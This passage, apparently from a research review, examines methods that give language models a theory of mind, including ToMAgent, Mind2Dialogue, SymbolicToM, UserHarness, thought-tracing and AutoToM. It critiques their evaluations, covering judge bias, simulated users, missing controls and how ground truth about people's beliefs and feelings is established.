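These conversations were between two copies of the same model, and each score is the average for both players. Hwang and colleagues also paired ToMAgent with untrained partners of four sizes. The 7B version achieved its own goal better than the model that was only prompted with three of these partners, and tied with the fourth. The 3B version did worse than the prompted model with two of the four. The average for both players usually rose even when ToMAgent's own score did not.

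Hwang and colleagues chose examples by averaging the two players' goal scores, which favours replies that give both sides something. It makes sense, then, that ToMAgent succeeded more often through compromise and by offering solutions. The untrained 3B model tended to repeat the same request, and its goal score fell when conversations could run longer, while ToMAgent's score kept rising up to 20 turns.

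#### A missing control

It isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on the content of the hypotheses about the partner. Writing them also gives a model time to plan, and Hwang and colleagues did not compare them with plans of the same length that don't mention anyone's mental state. They also did not test wrong or shuffled mental states.

A shuffled control would give the model playing Joel a hypothesis of the same style and length from an unrelated conversation. A wrong-hypothesis control might describe Hanna as delighted when her private instructions specify that she is angry. Replies would depend on the content of the hypothesis if the scores fell, but if the scores stayed the same, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as planning or a more polite style.

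A fall still wouldn't show that the original hypotheses were true. "She would like some credit for her work" fits most colleagues and should lead to better replies than a random paragraph, whether or not it fits Hanna. Checking whether the hypotheses are true requires comparing them with the partner's actual state. Sotopia makes part of this easy because it records the partner's private goal. When two copies of ToMAgent talk, the partner also writes down its own mental state before each turn, so researchers could compare the two accounts.

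### How far to trust the scores

A model judge can overrate models trained using its scores, because they partly learn to produce whatever it scores highly. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had scored highly for achieving goals. GPT-4 gave the best version 5.71 on the hard set, close to the 5.89 it gave an agent based on GPT-4 itself. People gave the small model 4.29 and the GPT-4 agent 5.25.

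Hwang and colleagues reduce this risk by using Gemini Flash to choose the training examples and GPT-5-mini to score the results. They also had three other models score the hard-set conversations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average of the goal, relationship and knowledge scores across all four judges is 2.97 for direct replies, 4.06 for the two-step prompt, 4.19 for ToMAgent and 4.28 for the version trained only on mental states. The benefit of writing mental states first holds up well across judges, but for this model the full training adds little further benefit.

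Their check with people is weaker. Three people read 25 conversations along with GPT-5-mini's reasons for its scores and judged whether the reasons were valid. By majority vote, they accepted 84% of the reasons for goal scores. Accepting a reasonable explanation is easier than arriving at the same score independently. Zhou and colleagues' correlations do come from independent scores, but they are for GPT-4 rather than GPT-5-mini.

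Some evidence also supports using model judges. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had models play games such as Werewolf, in which the rules decide who wins, and had a model judge score the transcripts on Sotopia's scales. When pairs of players were compared, the judge's scores agreed with the result of the game 92.5% of the time, counting ties in its scores as half. But the judge could see from the transcript how the game had gone. No rule decides whether Joel and Hanna's relationship has improved, so a judge has to estimate it, and may give a higher score because the conversation was polite. The problem extends beyond ToMAgent, since *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) lists three other training projects whose developers tested them only on Sotopia.

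The simulated partner is another reason for doubt, as it was for training on simulated moods. In Zhou and colleagues' hard scenarios, people were more strategic than GPT-4 and held on to their goals for longer. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each pick a few songs, while people kept arguing for their own choice. As a buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering its target price. A reply that persuades a model like this within four turns may not work on a stubborn person, and a hypothesis that predicts the model's reaction may not predict the person's.

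### Useful hypotheses and true ones

Hwang and colleagues define a useful hypothesis as one that helps the model reason about its partner and reach its goals. They say they are not trying to recover one true mental state. Their aim is reasonable for a dialogue system, but it limits what a reader can learn from the written hypotheses.

In one example, Sophia wants to sell her friend Miles the rights to a play at a fair price, and Miles has a limited budget. Before Miles has said a word, the model playing Sophia writes that he values her input and is eager to discuss the play. It has little evidence for this, though the assumption leads to a friendly opening. The untrained models haggle between $40,000 and $50,000 without settling. The trained ones cheerfully plan small community showings, but in nine turns neither mentions the rights or names a price. Just before Sophia's last line, the model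 writes that she aims to secure a fair price, but the line it gives her is about how excited she is.

ToMAgent also writes more about its partner than the prompted model does, with the share of statements about the partner rising from 77.7% to 82.4% for the 7B model. A model can write more about someone's mind and be wrong just as often, though Hwang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that ToMAgent is better at inferring mental states.

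True hypotheses might still prevail over false ones, because knowing what someone wants should make it easier to reach an agreement. *Is this the real life?* (2024) found that Sotopia agents achieved their goals more often when they could see each other's private information. In competitive bargaining, however, even agents that could see this information, such as the price a seller would accept, did not have a high success rate.

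Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, measured both success in negotiation and accuracy about the other side's priorities in the same conversations. Two models had to settle five issues, and each had a private table of how many points each possible outcome was worth to it. The models reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations. Afterwards, a model reading the transcript from one negotiator's side correctly named the other side's top priority only 51.2% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. Its stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

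The deals were poor. In each negotiation, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but 76.6% of the deals missed that outcome. Random deals that both sides would accept missed it about as often. The deals wasted 20.0% of the available value in the half of the negotiations with more accurate readings and 21.3% in the other half. If accuracy makes so little difference to outcomes in ToMAgent's conversations too, keeping only the successful candidates will do little to remove false hypotheses.

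Li and colleagues also found one reason for the errors. They gave the reading model the same transcripts but changed its own table of points. It named the other person's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched that person's, and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. The model was partly attributing its own priorities to the other side, an error that simulation theorists describe in people. All of these readings came from a single model, and the study did not test whether more accurate readings improve the deal.

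A useful account of someone's beliefs is more likely to be true when the task is to give that person a particular belief. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to do this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make Sally believe that the ball is in the box when it is in the basket, a model can let her see it in the box, send her out and then move it. A program tracks what each character has seen, so the result can be checked without a judge. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. It would be hard to do this reliably with a wrong idea of what Sally had seen. But these characters go wherever the model sends them and have no wishes, so they are much easier to understand than Hanna.

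### Learning from a teacher that knows the user's state

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) invents a speaker's mental state first and builds the conversation around it, whereas ToMAgent guesses the state and keeps the guesses that work. A simulator has a persona *p*, a description of a user. At each turn *t*, with *h*ₜ as the conversation so far, it goes through three steps.

1. It updates the user's hidden state: *s*ₜ ~ *P*(*s* | *p*, *s*ₜ₋₁, *h*ₜ)
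2. It writes the user's message from that state: *m*ₜ ~ *P*(*m* | *p*, *s*ₜ, *h*ₜ)
3. A teacher that can see the state writes the assistant's reply: *a*ₜ ~ *P*(*a* | *p*, *s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

"~" means a language model generates the text on the left from the information after the bar. The state covers the user's goals, beliefs, values, trust in the assistant, and current emotion and its cause. For Hanna, it might include "moderate resentment about the launch because the team dropped her plan without discussion". Her message might be just "Can you help me shorten this plan?" The teacher has the description of her resentment and could suggest keeping the parts she is proudest of.

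A student model then learns to produce the teacher's replies from the persona and the conversation, without the hidden state. The teacher doesn't have to infer why the user wrote something, because the simulator generates the reason before the message. If the message fits the state, the teacher's reading of the simulated user is correct by construction.

#### What the student can learn

Several hidden states can fit the same conversation, so the student cannot simply copy what the teacher would do for each one. With unlimited data and capacity, it would learn the average of the teacher's replies over those states:

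*q*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *q*(*s* | *x*) × *q*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

Here *x* is what the student sees, *y* is the reply and the sum runs over the possible states *s*. Suppose 70% of the simulated users who write "Fine, whatever works" are discouraged and 30% are busy. If the teacher encourages the discouraged ones and keeps its replies short for the busy ones, the student will learn to encourage 70% of the people who write this. These proportions come from the simulator, so if most real people who write it are busy, the student will usually be wrong about them.

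#### Results

Wang and colleagues trained three open models on 8,244 examples, of which 3,312 were dialogue and the rest were questions and answers based on the same simulated users. PrefEval tests whether a model's replies follow preferences that a user stated or implied earlier, and PersonaMem-v2 tests whether it can pick the reply that suits a user. To get credit for a BigToM story, a model has to answer correctly in both the true-belief and the false-belief version. The table gives the percentage correct before and after training.

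| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrefEval, writing a reply | 23.4 → 56.8 | 24.5 → 65.4 | 52.5 → 79.1 |
| PersonaMem-v2, choosing a reply | 32.0 → 42.0 | 23.9 → 37.5 | 30.1 → 40.3 |
| ToMi | 80.5 → 82.3 | 63.6 → 70.6 | 78.1 → 80.3 |
| BigToM, beliefs | 31.0 → 44.0 | 18.5 → 43.3 | 30.2 → 22.0 |
| BigToM, actions | 23.5 → 31.0 | 39.5 → 57.3 | 59.2 → 52.2 |

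All three models became much better at following a user's preferences. Qwen and Llama also improved at predicting beliefs and actions, but OLMo got worse at both. Its score on characters' beliefs fell to 22.0%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing between two answers in each version. Wang and colleagues list differences in earlier training among the possible causes but cannot say which is responsible.

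The two kinds of training example also had different effects. Training Llama only on dialogues raised its PrefEval score to 66.0%, as high as with the full mixture, but raised its average on the three theory-of-mind tests only from 40.5% to 46.3%. Training only on questions and answers raised that average to 52.3% but slightly lowered the PrefEval score. The amount of data also differed, which could explain some of the gap, but the results suggest that the dialogues mainly taught Llama how to reply, and that much of the improvement on belief questions came from practice at answering questions.

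Wang and colleagues did not train a student on replies from a teacher without access to the hidden state, so their results don't show how much that access matters. GPT-4o mini played both the user and the teacher, and on its own it scores only 21.1% on PrefEval. The students scored much higher, so something in the set-up must have made the teacher's replies better than GPT-4o mini's ordinary ones. The hidden state may have helped, but so may the persona, the instructions to personalise and the practice questions.

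The simulated users are also a weakness here. People who checked 1,240 of the conversations found 98% of them coherent and consistent with the persona and the hidden state. This shows that the simulator works as intended, but real users may write the same things for different reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the students in sustained conversations with real people.

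#### A hypothesis to read, or none

Joel can check the hypotheses that ToMAgent writes about Hanna. If it writes that she is in a hurry and he knows she has cleared her afternoon, he can correct it before he sends anything. Prompting for hypotheses takes no training, and writing them added about 4.5 seconds per turn in Hwang and colleagues' tests. But Joel may mistake a hypothesis for a finding about Hanna, when the model learned to write it because similar hypotheses had led to agreeable conversations.

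The Mind2Dialogue student model learned from replies based on the simulated user's actual state, so it may respond to a user's state. But it replies immediately, without writing an explanation that a developer could inspect. If it sends Hanna a soothing message, the developer can't tell from the message alone whether the model inferred that she was upset or soothes everyone. The developer would have to vary what Hanna writes and see whether the replies change.

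A developer could combine the two designs, because Mind2Dialogue's hidden states already exist as text. The student could learn to write down the user's state before replying, and comparing its account with the hidden state would show how often it was right. ToMAgent's hypotheses currently have no such reference to be checked against. The comparison would work only for simulated users, though, and a student that did well on it might have learned patterns specific to the simulator instead of how people behave.

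## Tracking beliefs with an explicit model that can be inspected

A paragraph about Hanna's state of mind, like those ToMAgent generates, is easy to read but hard to check, because it rarely shows which event led to which conclusion. Some methods record the attributed beliefs in a more explicit structure, such as a diagram of who saw what, a ledger of events, or a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. Joel could then find the entry he disagrees with, correct it, and see whether the answer changes.

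### Keeping a record of who saw what

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar et al., 2023) presents an early method of this kind, SymbolicToM. It keeps a graph of each character's beliefs, graphs of what each character thinks the others believe, and a graph of the true state of the world. Each graph is a network in which the points are people, objects and places, and the lines are relations such as "is in".

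In one story, Joel moves the demo phone from the drawer to the cupboard while Hanna is at lunch. SymbolicToM processes the sentence about the move in four steps.

1. It finds the lines in the true graph that the sentence contradicts, in this case "phone is in drawer".
2. A language model states the result of the action, "The phone is in the cupboard", and the program adds this to the true graph.
3. The program looks for witnesses, meaning everyone whose point in the graph connects to the new line. Joel is in the office, so he counts. Hanna has left, so she does not.
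4. It deletes the old line and makes the same changes in the witnesses' graphs.

Hanna's graph still shows the phone in the drawer, and so does the graph of what Joel thinks she believes. To answer "Where does Joel think Hanna will look?", the program takes that second graph, collects the story sentences its lines came from and gives them to a language model with the question "Where is the phone?" Each line is stored with its source sentence, so a reader can trace a wrong answer back to the step that caused it.

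On ToMi, SymbolicToM raised the accuracy of GPT-3 Davinci by 38 points, to 92%. A different GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on 6,000 ToMi examples, did better still, with 98.5%. But Sclar and colleagues also wrote three sets of stories that arranged the same kinds of sentence in new ways, and on these the fine-tuned model scored 51%, 68% and 32%. GPT-4 with SymbolicToM scored 100% on all three, compared with 58%, 62% and 97% without it. (GPT-3.5 went from 1% to 100% on one set, but mainly because it had been refusing to answer.)

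With reworded sentences, the program more often failed to delete an outdated line or added a wrong one. A single such mistake can leave a character with the wrong belief for the rest of the story.

The rule about witnesses is also crude, since it assumes that people notice everything that happens where they are. As Sclar and colleagues point out, someone in the USA doesn't witness everything that happens there. They also found that people use knowledge the rules leave out. In one ToMi story, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object from a basket to another container. According to the answer key, Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. Of the people asked, 80% agreed with the key when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry, presumably because a pantry is likely to be in the kitchen, where Ethan would have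 seen the apple arrive. The test was small, with 20 people, but it shows that a program can follow its rules perfectly and still disagree with most readers.

People also don't believe everything they hear. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, propose a richer record of what reached a person, in what order, from whom, and how credible the source was. If a trusted friend has told Sam that the bag labelled "chocolate" holds popcorn, Sam still believes the friend after reading the label. This is a theory with a small program to show that its parts fit together, and its predictions about people still need testing.

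### Rejecting answers that contradict the record

*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) uses a ledger that links each event to what a person observed, what they then believed and what they would do. For Hanna and the phone, the ledger might look like this.

| Event | What Hanna observes | Where she thinks the phone is | Where she would look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The phone is in the drawer | The phone in the drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
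| Joel tells her she is giving the demo | His words | Drawer | Drawer |
| She goes to lunch | Nothing new about the phone | Drawer | Drawer |
| Joel moves the phone | Nothing | Drawer | Drawer |

UserHarness tests each possible answer against the ledger. The program rejects "She will look in the cupboard" because that answer requires Hanna to know about the last event, which she did not observe. The language model translates the story into entries and checks the resulting proof. If the program cannot reach a conclusion, the language model answers the question itself under the same rules.

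Qian and colleagues also tried telling models to keep such a ledger in their own written reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over five tests: ToMi, BigToM, HiToM, MMToM-QA (about a person looking for things at home) and MuMA-ToM (about people who help or hinder each other).

| Procedure | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 72.6% | 50.7% | 45.9% |
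| Keep a ledger in written reasoning | 77.7% | 37.6% | 49.8% |
| UserHarness | 95.6% | 92.3% | 95.0% |

Asking the models for a ledger helped GPT-5.4 a little and made Llama worse. All three models improved a great deal when a program maintained and enforced the ledger. Some of the improvement may come from answer formatting, because Qian and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong. Qwen3-14B scored only 6.2% on ToMi when answering directly, which is too low for misunderstanding false beliefs to explain.

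Most surprisingly, a version that used fixed rules and no language model averaged 75.6%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 answering directly. The rules scored 100% on ToMi and between 86% and 94% on three other tests, but only 6.75% on BigToM, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. Qian and colleagues had refined the rules by looking at the test stories and questions, though not the answers. The rules therefore fit the way these tests are written, and I would not expect them to do nearly as well on Joel's email.

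These rules can pass ToMi without having a theory of mind, just as a robot can pass the mirror test without recognising itself. Qian and colleagues themselves warn that such tests may overestimate models' theory of mind.

Language models are poor at checking an explicit record of beliefs. When Qian and colleagues let models overrule a proof whenever they judged it flawed, average accuracy fell for every model tried. Many of the proofs the models rejected were correct, and the models often failed to fix the ones that were wrong.

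A ledger also helps little in interpreting "Fine, do it your way", much as filtering the story did not help with "Great". The recorded events are consistent with agreement, resentment and hurry, so they give no reason to reject any of these readings.

### When every reading fits

Bayes' rule, which the cause-word method used to recognise emotions, can rank readings that are all possible:

*P*(*h* | *a*) = *P*(*a* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / Σ *P*(*a* | *h*′) × *P*(*h*′)

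Here *h* is a hypothesis about Hanna and *a* is her action, in this case writing the message. *P*(*h*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before her message arrived. *P*(*a* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability that she would write this message if the hypothesis were true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses. *P*(*h* | *a*) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given her message. All the numbers in this example are invented.

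| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She agrees | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| She resents the decision | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| She is in a hurry | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.27, and dividing each by 0.27 gives the posteriors. Joel first thought that Hanna probably agreed, but given these numbers, people who agree seldom write like this, so resentment is now the best guess.

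Suppose Joel looks through old messages and finds that Hanna often wrote "Fine, do it your way" about ideas she had openly supported. He raises the likelihood of that message given agreement from 0.1 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The posteriors become 0.53 for agreement, 0.38 for resentment and 0.09 for hurry, so agreement replaces resentment as the most probable reading. This happens once the likelihood passes about 0.36. Joel may find it easier to argue about that one number than about a paragraph on Hanna's feelings.

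Joel can add new evidence in the same way, using the old posteriors as the new priors. Suppose he keeps his original numbers, and an hour later Hanna sends him useful comments on his plan. If the likelihood of sending them is 0.6 for someone who agrees, 0.1 for someone resentful and 0.2 for someone in a hurry, the probability of agreement rises to 0.54 and that of resentment falls to 0.32.

Cognitive scientists call this approach Bayesian theory of mind. They usually calculate the likelihoods by assuming that people act sensibly given what they believe and want, then infer the belief from the action. In a simple game, a program can calculate how likely a player who wants a key is to walk towards a certain box. Nobody has a formula for how likely a resentful colleague is to write "Fine", so newer methods use a language model to estimate it.

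### Carrying several guesses through a story

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, call their method thought-tracing. It follows one person through a text.

1. The model separates what the person does from what happens around them, and writes down what they perceive at each point.
2. It proposes four hypotheses about what the person is thinking, which start with equal weights.
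3. It rates how likely the person's action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six options that run from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". A program turns the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
4. If a few hypotheses have most of the weight, the program resamples, drawing four new ones at random in proportion to the weights. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.7 would take nearly three of the four places on average, while one with 0.05 would usually disappear.
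5. The model updates each remaining hypothesis in light of the next event, and the process repeats from the third step.

At the end, the model summarises the weighted hypotheses for each point in the story. A model then answers questions using both the story and these summaries. The tracing is done without access to the question, so the model cannot shape its account of the person to suit an answer.

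This is looser than Bayes' rule. The weights at each step depend only on how well the hypotheses explain the latest action, and earlier evidence counts only through the resampling and the wording of the hypotheses. When the four hypotheses become too similar, the model paraphrases them, which may not add any new ideas. If the true explanation drops out early, it may never return.

Kim and colleagues compared thought-tracing with step-by-step reasoning and with reasoning models. ParaphrasedToMi is Sclar and colleagues' reworded version of ToMi. The FANToM column uses that test's strict scoring.

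| Procedure | ParaphrasedToMi | BigToM | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, answer directly | 59.5% | 98.0% | 11.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 67.0% | 98.0% | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, thought-tracing | 76.0% | 98.8% | 41.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o, thought-tracing, then step by step | 74.3% | 99.2% | 54.7% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3% | 96.8% | 37.9% | 49.0% |

The gains on ParaphrasedToMi and FANToM are substantial. BigToM leaves almost no room for improvement, partly because Kim and colleagues kept only the 249 of 600 items on which more than 90% of human annotators agreed. On MMToM-QA, OpenAI's o1 scored up to 76.5%, higher than any model with thought-tracing.

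One of the MMToM-QA scores reported for GPT-4o reasoning step by step must be wrong, because the overall score (56.0%) is lower than the scores on both belief questions (82.3%) and goal questions (56.1%). If the belief and goal scores are right, the overall score should be about 69%, and thought-tracing added nothing to step-by-step reasoning on this test.

On ParaphrasedToMi, thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's accuracy on false beliefs from 38.5% to 84.5% but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 80.5% to 67.5%, so the model had become more likely to label beliefs as false. The gains for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B are more convincing because both models improved on true and false beliefs.

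In ablations, removing the step that works out what the person perceived lowered GPT-4o's score by 16.2 points on ParaphrasedToMi and 17.0 on FANToM. Giving all hypotheses equal weight lowered it by only 4.2 points on ParaphrasedToMi and did not lower it on FANToM. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from tracking who perceived what, as in SymbolicToM, and less from weighing one hypothesis against another.

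The models' mistakes about goals are a good example of bad likelihoods. When someone searching a house kept coming across the same object and leaving it there, models often guessed that the person wanted it. But someone who wanted the object would have picked it up the first time. A sound rating in the third step would have marked leaving it there as very unlikely under that goal, which would have counted heavily against that guess.

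### Adding variables when the answer is uncertain

Thought-tracing lets the model decide what a hypothesis should mention. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model choose the variables that matter for a question, such as what the person observed, believed and wanted, and how each depends on the others. The model then suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them. A program combines these estimates with Bayes' rule.

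AutoToM starts with a small model of the person and enlarges it if the answer is too uncertain. It scores each version by its utility:

*U* = −*H* − *C*

*H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one possibility is certain and 0.693 when two are equally likely. *C* is a penalty that grows with the number of hidden variables. If the utility is below a threshold, AutoToM tries adding different variables and keeps the one that raises the utility most. If the utility is still too low, it adds an earlier moment from the story.

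In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts making a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM's initial model included the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed. This left open whether she had seen the damage, so the model gave each answer a probability of 0.50. With an entropy of 0.693 and a penalty of 0.04, the model's utility was −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM added her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so if Kavya is using them, she probably thinks they are fresh.

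The invented posteriors for Hanna have an entropy of about 0.87, so with the same threshold AutoToM would continue its search, perhaps by considering the messages she sent before the decision. That would be sensible, but the utility increases with certainty, whether or not the answer is true. An extra variable with badly estimated probabilities could lead AutoToM to assign a high probability to Hanna being resentful and end the search.

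Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on the same five tests that Qian and colleagues later used, with GPT-4o supplying the hypotheses and probabilities.

| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | HiToM | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 77.0% | 82.4% | 44.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 63.4% |
| SimToM | 79.9% | 77.5% | 51.0% | 47.6% | 71.0% | 65.4% |
| AutoToM | 88.3% | 86.9% | 75.5% | 81.4% | 72.5% | 80.9% |
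| AutoToM with variables chosen by people | 88.8% | 86.8% | 79.8% | 84.0% | 74.0% | 82.7% |

AutoToM did nearly as well when it chose the variables itself as when people chose them. Selecting the relevant moments also improved its accuracy. Accuracy fell considerably when it used only the last moment. Using every moment required more computation and was also less accurate, perhaps because irrelevant events interfered with its inferences. A later version raised the MMToM-QA score to 83.0% and the average to 82.4%. In the published paper, Zhang and colleagues also report that AutoToM outperforms large reasoning models and that its confidence resembles people's.

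UserHarness scores higher than AutoToM even with small models, but its rules include separate instructions for each of the five tests. AutoToM has to work out what matters in each story, which is closer to Joel's situation.

### Which belief explains an action

A system with a perfect list of Hanna's beliefs would still have to choose which to mention. She believes that Joel works in her office and that the launch is this year, but neither belief would help him understand her message. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) proposes three qualities that make a belief a good explanation of what someone did.

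Accuracy is the probability that the person holds the belief, given everything they have been seen to do. Informativity is how much the statement would tell a listener who can see the situation but has not yet drawn any conclusions from the person's actions. Causal relevance is how far the belief accounts for the action, and Ying and colleagues calculate it as

*R* = [(1 − *N*) × *Nec*]ᵃ × [*N* × *Suf*]ᵇ

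*Nec*, for necessity, is the probability that the person would have acted differently without the belief. *Suf*, for sufficiency, is the probability that, with the belief, they would have acted as they did. *N* is how likely they already were to hold the belief, and *a* and *b* set how much each part counts. Someone who has just looked into an empty box is certain to believe it is empty, so *N* is 1, the first bracket is 0, and the belief scores 0 as an explanation.

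To see which qualities people care about, Ying and colleagues showed 41 participants animations of a player looking for keys hidden in boxes. After each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use them to describe the player. The table shows how well each quality predicted the average rankings, as a correlation where 1 is perfect.

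| Qualities used | Correlation with people's rankings |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativity | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

Causal relevance was the best single predictor, and adding accuracy and informativity barely helped. This doesn't show that people care little about accuracy, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose statements that were all plausible, so accuracy could do little to separate them. They also fitted the weights to the same rankings they were trying to predict, and in many scenes causal relevance favoured the same statement as accuracy and informativity combined.

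The formula also assumes that the player acts rationally. In one scene, the player walked to a distant box when a closer one might have held the key. The formula gave a low score to the statement that he thought the key was in one of the two boxes, because a rational player with that belief would have checked the closer one first. People ranked the statement higher than the formula did.

If people prefer beliefs that explain an action, they may also accept those beliefs too easily. "She resents the decision" is a satisfying explanation of "Fine, do it your way", while "she was catching a train" implies that the wording was almost accidental. Joel might find the first explanation more natural even if the second were true.

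### Where the checking stops

These structures differ in how much the answer depends on the record. AutoToM picks the answer with the highest calculated probability, so a reader can change an input and work out what the answer should be. In thought-tracing, a model is given the summaries before it answers, but its answer may not depend on them. UserHarness is somewhere in between, because the model chooses the answer only when the rules can't determine it.

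In each case, a language model supplies much of the structure's content. A reader can check the arithmetic that turns 0.6 into 0.67, but the 0.6 is a model's estimate of how a resentful person would write, and it may rest on the same association between "Fine" and resentment that a model would use to answer directly. Zhang and colleagues say that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out an important variable.

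A missing hypothesis is particularly hard to notice. Perhaps Hanna is about to leave the company and is relieved not to be responsible for the launch. If nobody listed this possibility, it has a probability of zero however much evidence supports it, and the posteriors of the other three still add up to 1.

Gurney and Marsella's theory makes a similar problem explicit. It gives each candidate explanation a fit score *f* between 0 and 1 and can combine the scores into an overall confidence:

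*C* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × …

If three readings of Hanna's message have fits of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the confidence is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.9. The paper describes this as confidence that the behaviour makes sense, which doesn't show that the best candidate is the only correct one. A user who saw "resentful, confidence 0.9" would very likely misunderstand it.

Joel could replace some of the model's estimates with evidence. He could count how often Hanna has written "Fine" when she agreed and how often when she was annoyed, and use those proportions as likelihoods. But he could only count messages for which he knows how she felt, and to find that out he would usually have to ask her.

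## Checking an explanation against what the person thought or felt

The obvious way to find out whether Hanna resented the decision is to ask her, but few of the tests so far asked anyone how they felt. Researchers have at least five sources of evidence about a mental state, and each can mislead them.

| Source of truth | In Hanna's case | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An author's stipulation | A story says she is resentful | It is true of a character, and real people may differ |
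| An outsider's label | Three colleagues read her message and call it cross | They may all make the same mistake |
| Her own report | She says how she felt | She may be polite, forget, or not know why she felt that way |
| Later behaviour | She is slow to help with the launch | She may just be busy |
| A recording of what she could see and hear | A video shows whether she was in the room when the team discussed the budget | She may not have noticed or cared |

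ToMATO's private thoughts and the hidden states of simulated users are stipulations, which make exact scoring possible.

Later behaviour is useful because it can be recorded without interpreting a feeling. In the inspection game, Sohail and colleagues compared a model's prediction of the employer's move with the actual move. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, while DeepSeek did not. But the employer was an algorithm, so a correct prediction showed only that the model had picked up a pattern in the algorithm's moves. With a human employer, several beliefs could lead to the same inspection.

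### Labels from outsiders

Most datasets of emotion in text rely on labels from people other than the writer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such labels match the writers' own. In the study, 123 American social media users submitted 729 of their posts and chose which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or "neutral". Other people then labelled the posts, as did five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives averages over the emotions.

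| Who labelled the posts | Labels that matched the writer's | Writer's emotions found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People of the writer's age group, gender and race | 38% | 29% |
| People who differed in at least two of these | 36% | 24% |
| Models | 38% | 50% |

The models did better than people overall, but only because they found more of the emotions. When they named an emotion, they were right about as often as people were. The models also agreed with one another more than people did, and a researcher who had not asked the writers what they felt could easily have mistaken this agreement for accuracy.

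The writers' labels have weaknesses too. Some posts were up to a year old, and the writers reported what each post expressed, which may differ from what they felt when they wrote it.

### A search recorded on video

Beliefs about where things are should be easier to check than feelings, because a camera can record what someone had in front of them. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used recordings of pairs of people searching a building. In each pair, a searcher wearing a head camera looked for coloured boxes while a director gave spoken instructions from a map with deliberate gaps and mistakes. Six of the 23 dialogues had video, with 1,142 utterances in total.

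After each utterance, annotators wrote down what each person now believed, wanted and had committed to, what each thought the other believed, and what both believed. If nothing had changed, they wrote "no change". OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a small Gemma model and a pair of people did this from the dialogue alone. Another pair of people also had the video, and their account was treated as correct. A model judge then compared the other accounts with this one and sorted the differences into four kinds.

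| Kind of error | Account made with video | Account made without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief contradiction | The searcher is at the cardboard box | The searcher is at room 1 |
| False belief | The director thinks there is a pink box in room 3 | The director thinks there is a green box in room 3 |
| Omission | The director now wants the searcher to go to corridor 2 | No change |
| Unsupported belief | No change | The searcher's goal is to follow the director's directions |

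Contradictions and false beliefs are hard to tell apart. The paper defines a contradiction as the searcher and the director holding opposite beliefs. This definition would count some correct accounts as errors, because a director with a faulty map can really disagree with the searcher about where a box is. The judge's instructions instead describe a conflict between two annotators. The example in those instructions is also doubtful, because the cardboard box could be at room 1.

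These are the counts over all six dialogues.

| Kind of error | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | People without video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief contradictions | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| False beliefs | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Omissions | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
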